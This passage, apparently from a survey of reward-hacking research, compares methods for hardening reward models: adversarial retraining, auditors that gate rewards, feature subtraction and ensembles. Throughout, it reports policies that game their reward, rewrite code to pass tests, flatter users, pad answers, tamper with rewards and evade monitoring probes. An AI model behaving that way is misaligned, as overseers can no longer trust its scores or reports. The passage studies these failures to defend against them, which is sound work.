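To test the reward models, they edited a rejected answer for up to 512 steps and counted a success if it scored higher than the preferred answer. For inserted sentences, any rise in score counted as a success. The table gives the success rates of four attacks.

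| Training against | Typos and simple word edits | Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination of methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack helped only partly against others. Training against a combination of attacks worked best overall, but plausible word swaps still nearly always succeeded, taking 83 steps on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues allowed so many steps because a shorter attack makes a reward model look more robust than it is.

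The researchers also trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the new reward models. A language-model judge preferred the policy trained with the combined method in about 46% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 40–43%. The combined-method policy also stayed closer to its starting model. These results are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, and the difference in quality is modest.

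It is unclear whether this approach is better or worse than Adv-RM. Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin's team did not test its reward models against standard attacks. Tamber's own tests did not include a trained attacker. The two methods also cover different mistakes, since damaging an answer in ways researchers have listed may not reveal that a reward model favours answers without punctuation.

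An attacker that writes only ordinary language also leaves much of the possible text unexplored. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that top-ranked reward models can score gibberish above answers by GPT-5.

### New exploits after the repair

A retrained reward model can still be hacked in principle, like any fixed reward. How well it works in practice depends on how hard the remaining exploits are to find.

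*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures of a policy and its reward model together. A language model combined a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request that looked innocent, then wrote one harmful and one safe response to it. The software checked whether the policy complied with the request and whether the reward model scored the harmful response highly. Later attempts were more likely to use combinations that had exposed a weakness.

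Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model first, because a policy trained on the faulty one would relearn the same faults. For a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion, the search took nine hours on eight A100 chips and the repairs took four hours. In the first round, 63.5% of attempts exposed a weakness, compared with 4.3% in a second round against the repaired models. On a standard test of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 75% to 95%, but the share of harmless requests that the policy wrongly refused also rose, from 7% to 10%.

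The second round tested the repair against the same kind of search. The requests still came from a fixed list of topics and tactics, and a language model again judged which responses were harmful. Three security researchers agreed with that judge on nearly all of 100 sampled cases, but the sample could not include harms that the search never produced. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge limits what the method can find.

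A stronger attacker can find exploits that a weaker one misses. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 49 programming tasks in which a set of tests decides whether a solution earns the reward. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, wrote programs that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution in 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%, against the same tests. A failed search for exploits, such as the one after Adv-RM's second round, can therefore result from a weak attacker as well as from a robust reward.

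In the same work, language models wrote additional tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of these tests rejected the reference solution. A developer who added them without first running them on that solution would have penalized correct work.

The clearest negative result comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a policy to reply to patients in mental-health counselling, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. During training, a language model read samples of the replies and described behaviour that the reward model seemed to favour wrongly. One harmless-looking example was beginning with "Okay", which about 60% of replies ended up doing when nothing penalised it.

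Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of the listed behaviours and the preferred reply showed none, and added them to about 30,000 original examples. A policy trained on the new reward model hacked it too. The policy's score on an independent counselling benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new. The reward model's accuracy on its own test set had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and did not indicate that the new model could still be hacked.

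The way Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred replies may have contributed, because each had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. This rule excludes poor replies, but it also favours any exploit missing from the list, which retraining could then strengthen. They also retrained only once. Their result is compatible with that of Adv-RM, which was reported only to delay reward hacking. They concluded that developers should keep looking for exploits while the policy trains and subtract a penalty for each one from the reward, an approach closer to auditing than to Adv-RM.

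### Making policy training less sensitive to the reward model's errors

Retraining is not the only way to use examples of exploits. *HARVE* (2026) changes only the last step of a reward model, which usually multiplies a list of activations $h$ by a list of weights $w$ to produce the score. By comparing the activations for matching good and hacked answers, the method finds directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ that are associated with hacking. If these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, removing them from the weights gives

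$$w' = w - \sum_i (w \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

Changes in the activations along these directions then no longer affect the score. In tests on eight reward models, the method worked better than the fine-tuning baselines and preserved the models' general ability. Like retraining, though, it needs examples of the exploits to be removed.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, left the reward model unchanged and needed no examples. Their attacker is a mathematical one, which asks how far someone would have to change the reward model's final weights to reverse the effect of an answer on the policy. In the training method they used, the policy writes several answers to a prompt. It becomes more likely to repeat those that score above the group's average and less likely to repeat the others. If $A_j$ is the distance of answer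 $j$ from the average score, $h_j$ its activations and $\bar h$ the group's average activations, the smallest change that reverses the sign of $A_j$ has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

The method multiplies $A_j$ by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the error to guard against. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and two answers have activations at a distance of 1 from the average. If one leads by 0.5, it keeps 60% of its influence. The other leads by only 0.1 and gets a factor of −1, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely.

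Ono and colleagues compared policies by how often a gold model rated their answers above human-written ones. Their method came first in five of six settings, with the largest gains for small reward models and limited preference data. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 21% to 60%. A training step took no longer than usual, so the method requires far less computation than training an attacker. However, they used the gold model to tune every method, and a developer outside such an experiment would not have one.

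The method also measures only how easily the sign could change. If the reward model gives an exploit a very high score relative to its distance from the other answers, the exploit keeps most of its influence. Training still needed a KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed under the weakest penalty tested, whether or not the method was used.

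## Lowering the reward when an auditor suspects exploitation

The exploits that an attacker finds can also be used to train a separate model, called an auditor, which estimates whether a high score came from exploitation. The reward model then stays as it is, and the software lowers the reward of suspicious answers while the policy trains. Beigi and colleagues proposed this in February 2026 as Adversarial Reward Auditing, or ARA. It has two stages:

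1. An attacker and an auditor train against each other. The attacker looks for answers that a frozen reward model scores highly and that also get past the auditor, while the auditor learns to recognise them.
2. The developers freeze the auditor and train a policy. Its reward is the reward model's score multiplied by a factor close to 1 for answers the auditor trusts and close to 0 for answers it distrusts.

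The ARA team tested the method on three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), padding summaries, and code gaming (where a program manipulates its tests instead of solving the problem).

### How the attacker and the auditor train

The auditor is a small network with 25 to 50 million parameters. Its input is the 4,096 activations, $h$, from which the reward model computes its score. Its output, $A(h)$, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents its confidence that the answer is genuine. Two answers with the same score can have very different activations, so the auditor's input contains information that the score leaves out.

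In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, the policy's own activations shifted during training until they evaded the probe. ARA's auditor instead reads the reward model's activations. Training the policy does not alter the reward model, so the policy can get past the auditor only by changing what it writes.

With $R$ for the frozen reward model's score, the objective of the attacker $\pi_{\text{att}}$ is

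$$\max_{\pi_{\text{att}}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(h)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{att}} \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

ARA sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.1. Suppose the attacker writes an exploit with a score of 0.89. If the auditor's confidence is 0.21, the first two terms add up to 0.89 − 0.78 = 0.11. If the attacker rewrites the exploit so that the confidence rises to 0.8, they add up to 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78.

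The logarithm helps an attacker that the auditor catches most of the time. Raising the confidence from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.35 to this objective, but it would add only about 0.03 if the attacker were trained on the reward the policy will later receive, which is the score times the square of the confidence. When the ARA team trained the attacker on that reward instead, the share of its answers that were real exploits fell from 71% to 44%.

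However, the attacker's objective doesn't require the answer to be bad. A genuine answer with a score of 0.91 and a confidence of 0.89 earns 0.85, more than either version of the exploit. Adv-RM, the attack method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses a second reward model to discourage good answers. ARA's objective has no term that does this, which may be why 29% of its attacker's answers were not exploits. If any of these were labelled as exploits in the training data, they would train the auditor to treat good answers as exploits.

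The auditor's positive examples are answers that a check against the truth has confirmed as genuine, and its negative examples come from the attacker. A selection score favours hard cases, meaning answers that earn a high reward and that the auditor still tends to accept. The attacker gets five updates for each update of the auditor. The software also stores 1,000 past examples, for the same reason that Cai and colleagues kept a store for their critic. Reducing ARA's store to 250 examples raised the final rate of code gaming from 18.4% to 25.0%.

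The ARA team measured detection by AUC, here the chance that the auditor scores a randomly chosen genuine answer as more likely to be genuine than a randomly chosen exploit, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An auditor trained only to classify answers averaged 0.76. Adding a second objective that pushes its internal representations of genuine answers and exploits further apart raised the average to 0.82.

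### The gated reward

In the second stage, the policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\, A(h)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. With $\gamma = 0$ the auditor has no effect. The ARA team used 2 for sycophancy and padding and 3 for code. The first two rows of the table use the average score and confidence for genuine answers and for exploits. The last two are invented cases.

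| Answer | Score | Confidence | Reward with γ = 2 | Reward with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average genuine answer | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Average exploit | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Good answer in an unfamiliar style | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Exploit that fools the auditor | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The reward model gives the average exploit and the average genuine answer nearly the same score, but after gating the genuine answer earns about 18 times as much. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that gating removes three quarters of the reward even when the auditor is only unsure, so a policy learns to avoid good answers that look unusual. This probably explains why usefulness peaked at a moderate $\gamma$ in the experiments, which tested values up to 8.

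Multiplication also lowers the reward only when the score is positive. If an exploit scored −1, a confidence of 0.21 would raise its reward to −0.04. Many reward models produce negative scores, so a developer would have to rescale them first.

### Auditing compared with retraining

The ARA team compared auditing with Adv-RM and with a version of retraining that added exploits from ARA's own attacker to the reward model's training data, without an auditor. The policies were based on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

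| Method | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Retraining on the ARA attacker's exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The third row separates the effect of better attacks from the effect of the auditor. Switching from Adv-RM to the ARA attacker's exploits lowered code gaming by about 4 points, and using those exploits to train an auditor instead of a new reward model lowered it by another 14. The same two changes lowered sycophancy by 4.5 and 6.7 points. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the auditor.

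One possible reason is that a retrained reward model must still combine quality and suspicion in a single number. Corrections for exploits can also change how it scores ordinary answers. An auditor only has to detect exploitation, and developers can adjust $\gamma$ without retraining anything.

ARA's advantage held across 21 variations, each changing one of the first stage's settings. Code gaming stayed between 17.5% and 29.6%, always below the figure for retraining. But the advantage disappeared with a weaker auditor design, which had an average AUC of 0.70 and left code gaming at 42.6%, worse than both forms of retraining.

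Adv-RM was also at a disadvantage because it works without ground-truth checks, while ARA's auditor relies on them for its positive examples. And developers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

Earlier results with Llama-2-7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters, show what happened to the quality of the answers.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Auditing |
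|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 38.4% |
| Helpfulness | 41.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 148 | 347 | 162 |
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 61.3% | 19.6% |
| Problems solved on hidden tests | 28.5% | 34.2% | 35.8% |

For sycophancy, auditing kept the whole gain in helpfulness and nearly all of the original honesty. The code results are more mixed, because the policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before training. Compared with ordinary training, gaming fell by about 42 points, but the share of solved problems rose by only 1.6 points. Most of the solutions no longer counted as gaming must therefore have been honest failures or undetected gaming, which gives little support to the ARA team's claim that suppressing exploits redirects training towards real problem-solving.

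Some gaming may have gone undetected, because GPT-4 decided which solutions counted as gaming. GPT-4 also judged factual accuracy in the sycophancy experiment, where it was given the correct answer. Language models are fairly good at this kind of judgement. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, checked a language-model judge against human reviewers on programming tasks and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six newer models on 5,021 examples from six collections of reward hacking and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.96. The four strongest models with complete results recognised direct tampering with the reward in 98–100% of cases, but their overall accuracy was 11 to 16 points lower on records of agents using tools over many steps.

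GPT-4 was not among the six, and errors of this size could explain a fall from 56.9% to 18.4% only if they were concentrated in the audited policy's answers. They might be, because a policy trained to satisfy an auditor may be left with mainly subtle exploits, which are the hardest for any judge to spot. The results on hidden tests and summary length do not depend on GPT-4, and both favour auditing.

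### An auditor that stops learning

The auditor in the ARA paper no longer changes during policy training. The paper describes it as gating the reward continuously, but this only means that the software applies the gate to every answer. The gated reward is therefore fixed, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes the same point informally about any reward model combined with a monitor.

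ARA's auditor misses 5 to 9% of exploits, and the effect on training depends on which ones it misses. Suppose it misses a random 7%, giving those a confidence of 0.92 that they are genuine and the other exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, exploits then earn about 0.09 on average, compared with 0.72 for genuine answers, so training does not favour them. But if the missed 7% share a recognisable style, the policy can learn to write only that kind of exploit, which earns 0.75, more than genuine answers. The real detectors that Wong and colleagues tested failed in this way.

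The auditor's one advantage over those detectors is that it trained against an opponent trying to get past it. The attacker should already have found the easiest systematic errors, and the auditor has learned from them. In the ARA team's runs, the policy's true performance continued to track its reward, whereas ordinary training on code began to go wrong after about 1,000 steps. This is good evidence for the length of those runs, but it doesn't show what would happen with a stronger policy, or with one that trained for much longer than the attacker did.

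The reported accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the AUC. For exploits of the kind it trained on, the auditor had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.84, so in roughly one of every five or six pairs of an exploit and a genuine answer, it gave the exploit the higher confidence. To miss as few as 5 to 9% of exploits, a detector with that AUC would have to flag roughly a quarter or more of genuine answers. Yet the average confidence for genuine answers was 0.89. The figures probably come from test sets of different difficulty, and the harder one may be closer to what a policy produces during training.

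Other experiments suggest that keeping the checker up to date would help. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe on the policy's activations was used to penalise forbidden tool calls in a number puzzle. The penalty suppressed the hack, and the effect carried over to a chess task in which the policy could look up the best move in a forbidden file. In some cases the original probe became less reliable during training, but a probe refitted to the changed policy recovered a detection score of 0.97–0.98 every time, so the information was still in the activations.

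*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) kept auditing throughout training, in a much simpler setting. A model with 500 million parameters had to replace each digit in a sequence by given rules, and the checker that set the reward looked at only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. With ordinary training, reward rose while correctness fell. Using audits to correct the training increased correctness and reduced copying, even when the probability of an audit was only 25%. Partial audits during training can therefore be useful, at least when there is only one exploit to look for.

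ARA could borrow this idea by updating the auditor during the second stage, but that would require new labelled examples, and positive examples are difficult to get. Identifying them requires someone who knows the right answer for factual questions, and hidden tests for code. A developer with hidden tests could also include them in the reward directly. Advice, essays and research plans, where reward models are most needed, often have no such check.

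The first stage took at most about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs, since the reported training time may also include policy training. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a small auditor can detect exploits equally well from the activations of a much larger reward model. In the ARA experiments, subtler exploits needed larger auditors: 25 million parameters for padding, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code gaming. Increasing the size to 85 million improved results by less than 2%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes ARA but does not test it, and no independent group seems to have published a replication.

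### Exploits that spread to other tasks

An auditor trained on known tasks is most useful if it also works on new ones. The ARA team first tested whether exploits transfer between tasks by training the attacker on one task and testing it on the others. Training only on code gaming raised the attacker's sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

These results agree with those of MacDiarmid and colleagues on wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes experiments by Denison and colleagues, in which models that had practised simple ways of gaming a score sometimes tampered with their own reward, despite not having trained on tampering. The survey's explanation is that a policy can learn to look for whatever an evaluator rewards most reliably, a habit that is useful in any task with an imperfect evaluator.

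The ARA team went further and claimed that exploits from different tasks compound, so that training on all three produces more hacking than training on any one. Their figures support this only for padding, where the rate rose from 52.3% to 78.1%. Sycophancy was slightly lower, at 72.4% after training on sycophancy alone and 68.9% after training on all three tasks, and code gaming was lower too.

Auditors spread less well than exploits. The table gives the AUC of each auditor on each task.

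| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Padding | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Padding | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The auditor loses little accuracy when it is trained on sycophancy and tested on padding, or the reverse. The two seem to exploit similar features of the reward model, and their activations largely overlap. The auditor does only slightly better than guessing when it transfers between either of them and code gaming. The ARA paper acknowledges that code gaming probably needs its own training data.

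The paper nevertheless reports useful protection across this gap. An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, and one trained on code reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 54.8%. These are surprisingly large reductions for an auditor with an AUC of 0.58. A simpler explanation is that any gate shrinks the rewards, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger and keeps the policy closer to its starting model. In the same experiments, ordinary training with a KL penalty resulted in 48.5% code gaming and 58.3% sycophancy, only slightly worse than with the auditors trained on the other task.

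This asymmetry favours the policy, because an exploit learned in one task can make others more likely, while the auditor for the first task may be almost useless against them. Training one auditor on all three tasks worked nearly as well as training one for each, with 39.2% sycophancy and 21.4% code gaming, but developers have to think of the tasks in advance. Quan and colleagues got somewhat better results when they fine-tuned a language model to detect hacking and tested it on a collection left out of its training. Fine-tuning improved the average AUC for five of the six collections, though these often contained related kinds of hacking.

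### Splitting the reward into clean and hacking parts

The gate reduces the whole reward of a suspicious answer, including any part the answer deserved. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), another method from February, tries to remove only the undeserved part. It works backwards from a trained policy, and needs samples from the policy before and after training but no access to the reward model.

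The first step reconstructs the reward that the policy seems to have been maximising. A new network learns to pick out one answer from the trained policy among four from the original policy. Like an ideal discriminator, it learns the log ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the original, so its score measures how training changed that probability. On five known reward models, the reconstructed scores ranked answers much as the reward models did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89.

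The second step uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Because the last layer of the reconstructed reward model is linear, the model's score is approximately the sum of these features' contributions.

The third step finds the features responsible for hacking. It requires a small set of answers already known to be hacks. For each feature, the method compares the average contribution in these answers, $\bar H_i$, with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its contributions in general:

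$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A feature counts as a hacking feature if it raises the reward of hacked answers and its $H_i$ is above 2. Suppose a feature for restating the question usually contributes 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but contributes 0.3 in hacked answers. Its $H_i$ is 4, so it counts as a hacking feature. Suppose another feature, for relevant detail, contributes 0.6 in hacked answers and 0.5 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its $H_i$ is 0.5, so it does not count, even though its contribution is larger.

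The reward then splits into $R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{hack}}$, and further training uses

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{clean}} - \eta\, R_{\text{hack}}$$

Suppose a padded answer has a clean part of 0.6 and a hacking part of 0.3, while a concise answer has parts of 0.7 and 0.05. The padded answer originally scored higher, 0.9 to 0.75. Under the new reward with $\eta = 1$, the padded answer gets 0.3 and the concise one gets 0.65.

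The method found 22 hacking features for a policy that padded its answers, including restating the question, unnecessary caveats and long lists. It found 19 for a policy that refused too many harmless requests, including stock refusals and hedging. The table compares ignoring the hacking part with subtracting it. Its figures for the true reward and the gap come from a separate experiment in which the true reward was known.

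| Training | True reward | Gap between proxy and true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| InfoRM, a method that filters out irrelevant information | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Hacking part subtracted | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The policy refused 91.2% of harmful requests after the hacking part was subtracted, compared with 89.8% before, so it did not become less safe. Most of the improvement came from ignoring the hacking features, and subtracting them added a little more. Subtracting a feature is riskier than ignoring it, because the policy then loses reward even when the feature is legitimate, as a caveat in medical advice often is.

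Beigi and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The method repairs a policy only after the developers have paid to train it, and it needs about 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so it is of little use against hacks that nobody expects. A third limit is that the reconstruction can only recover rewards for behaviour that the policy adopted, so it misses any exploit that the policy had not yet discovered. Further training could then lead the policy to that exploit, since the repaired reward also stays the same during training.

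This method lacks examples of exploits that a policy has not yet found, which ARA's attacker is meant to supply. But ARA needs access to the reward model's activations, which outside researchers seldom have. Beigi and colleagues did not compare the two methods or try them together.

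## Scoring with several reward models, and the errors they share

Developers can get a second opinion without the examples of exploits that an auditor needs to learn from. They train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and combine their scores. Amodei and colleagues included the idea in their 2016 list as "Multiple Rewards". The rewards could be separate physical implementations of one formula or different proxies for the same goal, and designers could average them, take the minimum or combine them in some other way. The office robot might be scored using a ceiling camera as well as its own, so covering its own camera would raise only one of the two scores. But Amodei and colleagues warned that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards together. In this example, the robot could fool both cameras by switching off the lights.

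### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The last rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, so an answer loses reward when the models disagree about it. The table applies the rules to four invented answers, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

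| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Exploit that one model overrates | 5.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.3 | −0.41 |
| Very good answer that one model underrates | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.1 | 1.60 | 0.1 | 1.32 |
| Exploit that all models overrate | 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

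The mean ranks the first exploit above the ordinary good answer, and the two cautious rules reverse that order. The drawback is that the minimum puts the very good answer below the exploit. No rule lowers the score of the exploit in the last row, and the cautious rules rank it first because the models give it similar scores.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from a single formula:

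$$\tilde R = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the minimum. Expanding the formula and keeping the first two terms gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. The dropped terms matter when one score is extreme. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives the first exploit a score of 0.59, while the variance rule gives it −0.41. If the fooled model raised its score from 5 to 10, the full formula's result would hardly change, but the variance rule's would fall to −5.1.

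The models' scores also have to be comparable. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its Bradley-Terry loss. If one model's scores are shifted up by 3 and another's aren't shifted, the minimum will nearly always come from the second. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

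### Five copies of one reward model

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models. The five started from the same pretrained model and used the same training data, differing only in the random initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and each reward model, in the main runs, 44 million. The researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators.

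In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score never turned downwards with the minimum or the variance rule, and it did so with the mean only when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced the decline in the gold score but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean apparently moved towards answers that only some of the models overrated. Four reward models did clearly better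 than three, but a fifth added little.

This setting suits ensembles because the reward models could not inherit a systematic bias from human annotators. A gold model produced the labels, and the mistakes added to them were random.

### Reward models with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, using a different random seed for each version. They then fine-tuned every version five times for each task, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of separately pretrained models with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

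On data similar to their training data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones for summarising Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they did not.

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to misjudge the same answers, because fine-tuning starts from the features acquired in pretraining. When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 points higher than a random one. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore error by the measure of the differently pretrained models, and scoring with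 models that shared the pretraining revealed less than half of that error.

In the same task, a single reward model produced summaries that beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% if they differed only in fine-tuning and to 90.0% if they differed in pretraining. The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The next table shows how policies trained as assistants scored under a larger reward model as the KL penalty weakened.

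| Reward during training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

An ensemble of reward models with different pretraining delayed the collapse, but even it performed worse under the weakest penalty. The larger reward model had also learned from the same preference data, so it could share some of the errors it was supposed to measure. PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on those preferences, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model.

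Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that the most diverse ensembles had failed to stop:

- Assistants wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post doubled too.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

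All the ensemble members rewarded these changes. The preference data slightly favoured longer summaries and copying, and training amplified both preferences far beyond anything in the data. Lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones, so a simple check of the data would not have predicted the exploit involving lists.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble is a good measure of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that the models can all give similar, wrong scores to answers far from their training examples. Training moves the policy towards such answers. Subtracting the variance of the scores does not help there, because the scores differ little.

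### Cheaper ensembles, and distance instead of disagreement

Pretraining a large language model five times is too expensive for most developers, and later work mostly tried to make ensembles cheaper. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three scoring layers to one shared language model. The resulting policy reached a gold score similar to that of a policy trained with three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other variants, including one that averages the parameters of several reward models into one and another that gives each member its own small set of trainable parameters. These methods save computation by sharing the pretrained model, but Eisenstein and colleagues traced many of the errors that ensemble members share to that model.

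Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, avoided relying on disagreement. Their reward model, InfoRM, learns an internal representation that keeps information about human preferences and discards the rest. The method then measures how far an answer's representation $h$ lies from those of the starting model's answers, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

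$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers were consistently far from the mean, while ordinary answers by the trained policy stayed close. Miao and colleagues therefore penalised distance from the mean during training. This penalty could lower the reward of an exploit that every member of an ensemble overrates, but it could also lower the reward of a good answer of a new kind. GPT-4 labelled which answers were hacked, so any exploits it missed would be absent from the evidence.

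### What two checkers miss together

The benefit of a second checker depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss a share $p$ of exploits, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of exploits, both miss 1% when their errors are independent and 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. A policy needs only one exploit that passes both. Over 50 independently drawn kinds of exploit, the chance that at least one passes both checkers is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, with independent errors and $1 - 0.945^{50}$, or about 94%, with correlated ones. With a single checker the chance is 99.5%, so at a correlation of 0.5 the second checker hardly reduces it.

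In this calculation, either checker can veto an answer, which makes false positives more common. If each flags 5% of good answers, the two together flag 9.75% if their errors are independent and 7.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

With a third checker, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all the checkers miss the same case. If each checker misses 10% of cases and every pair jointly misses 5.5%, all three may miss anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. At 5.5%, the third checker catches nothing that gets past the first two. Developers therefore need to measure how often the whole panel fails, which takes many examples because such failures are rare.

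### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed panels whose scores are averaged, including panels of language-model judges. If $J$ judges have errors of equal size and an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

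To see what disagreement measures, split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all judges share and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. Then

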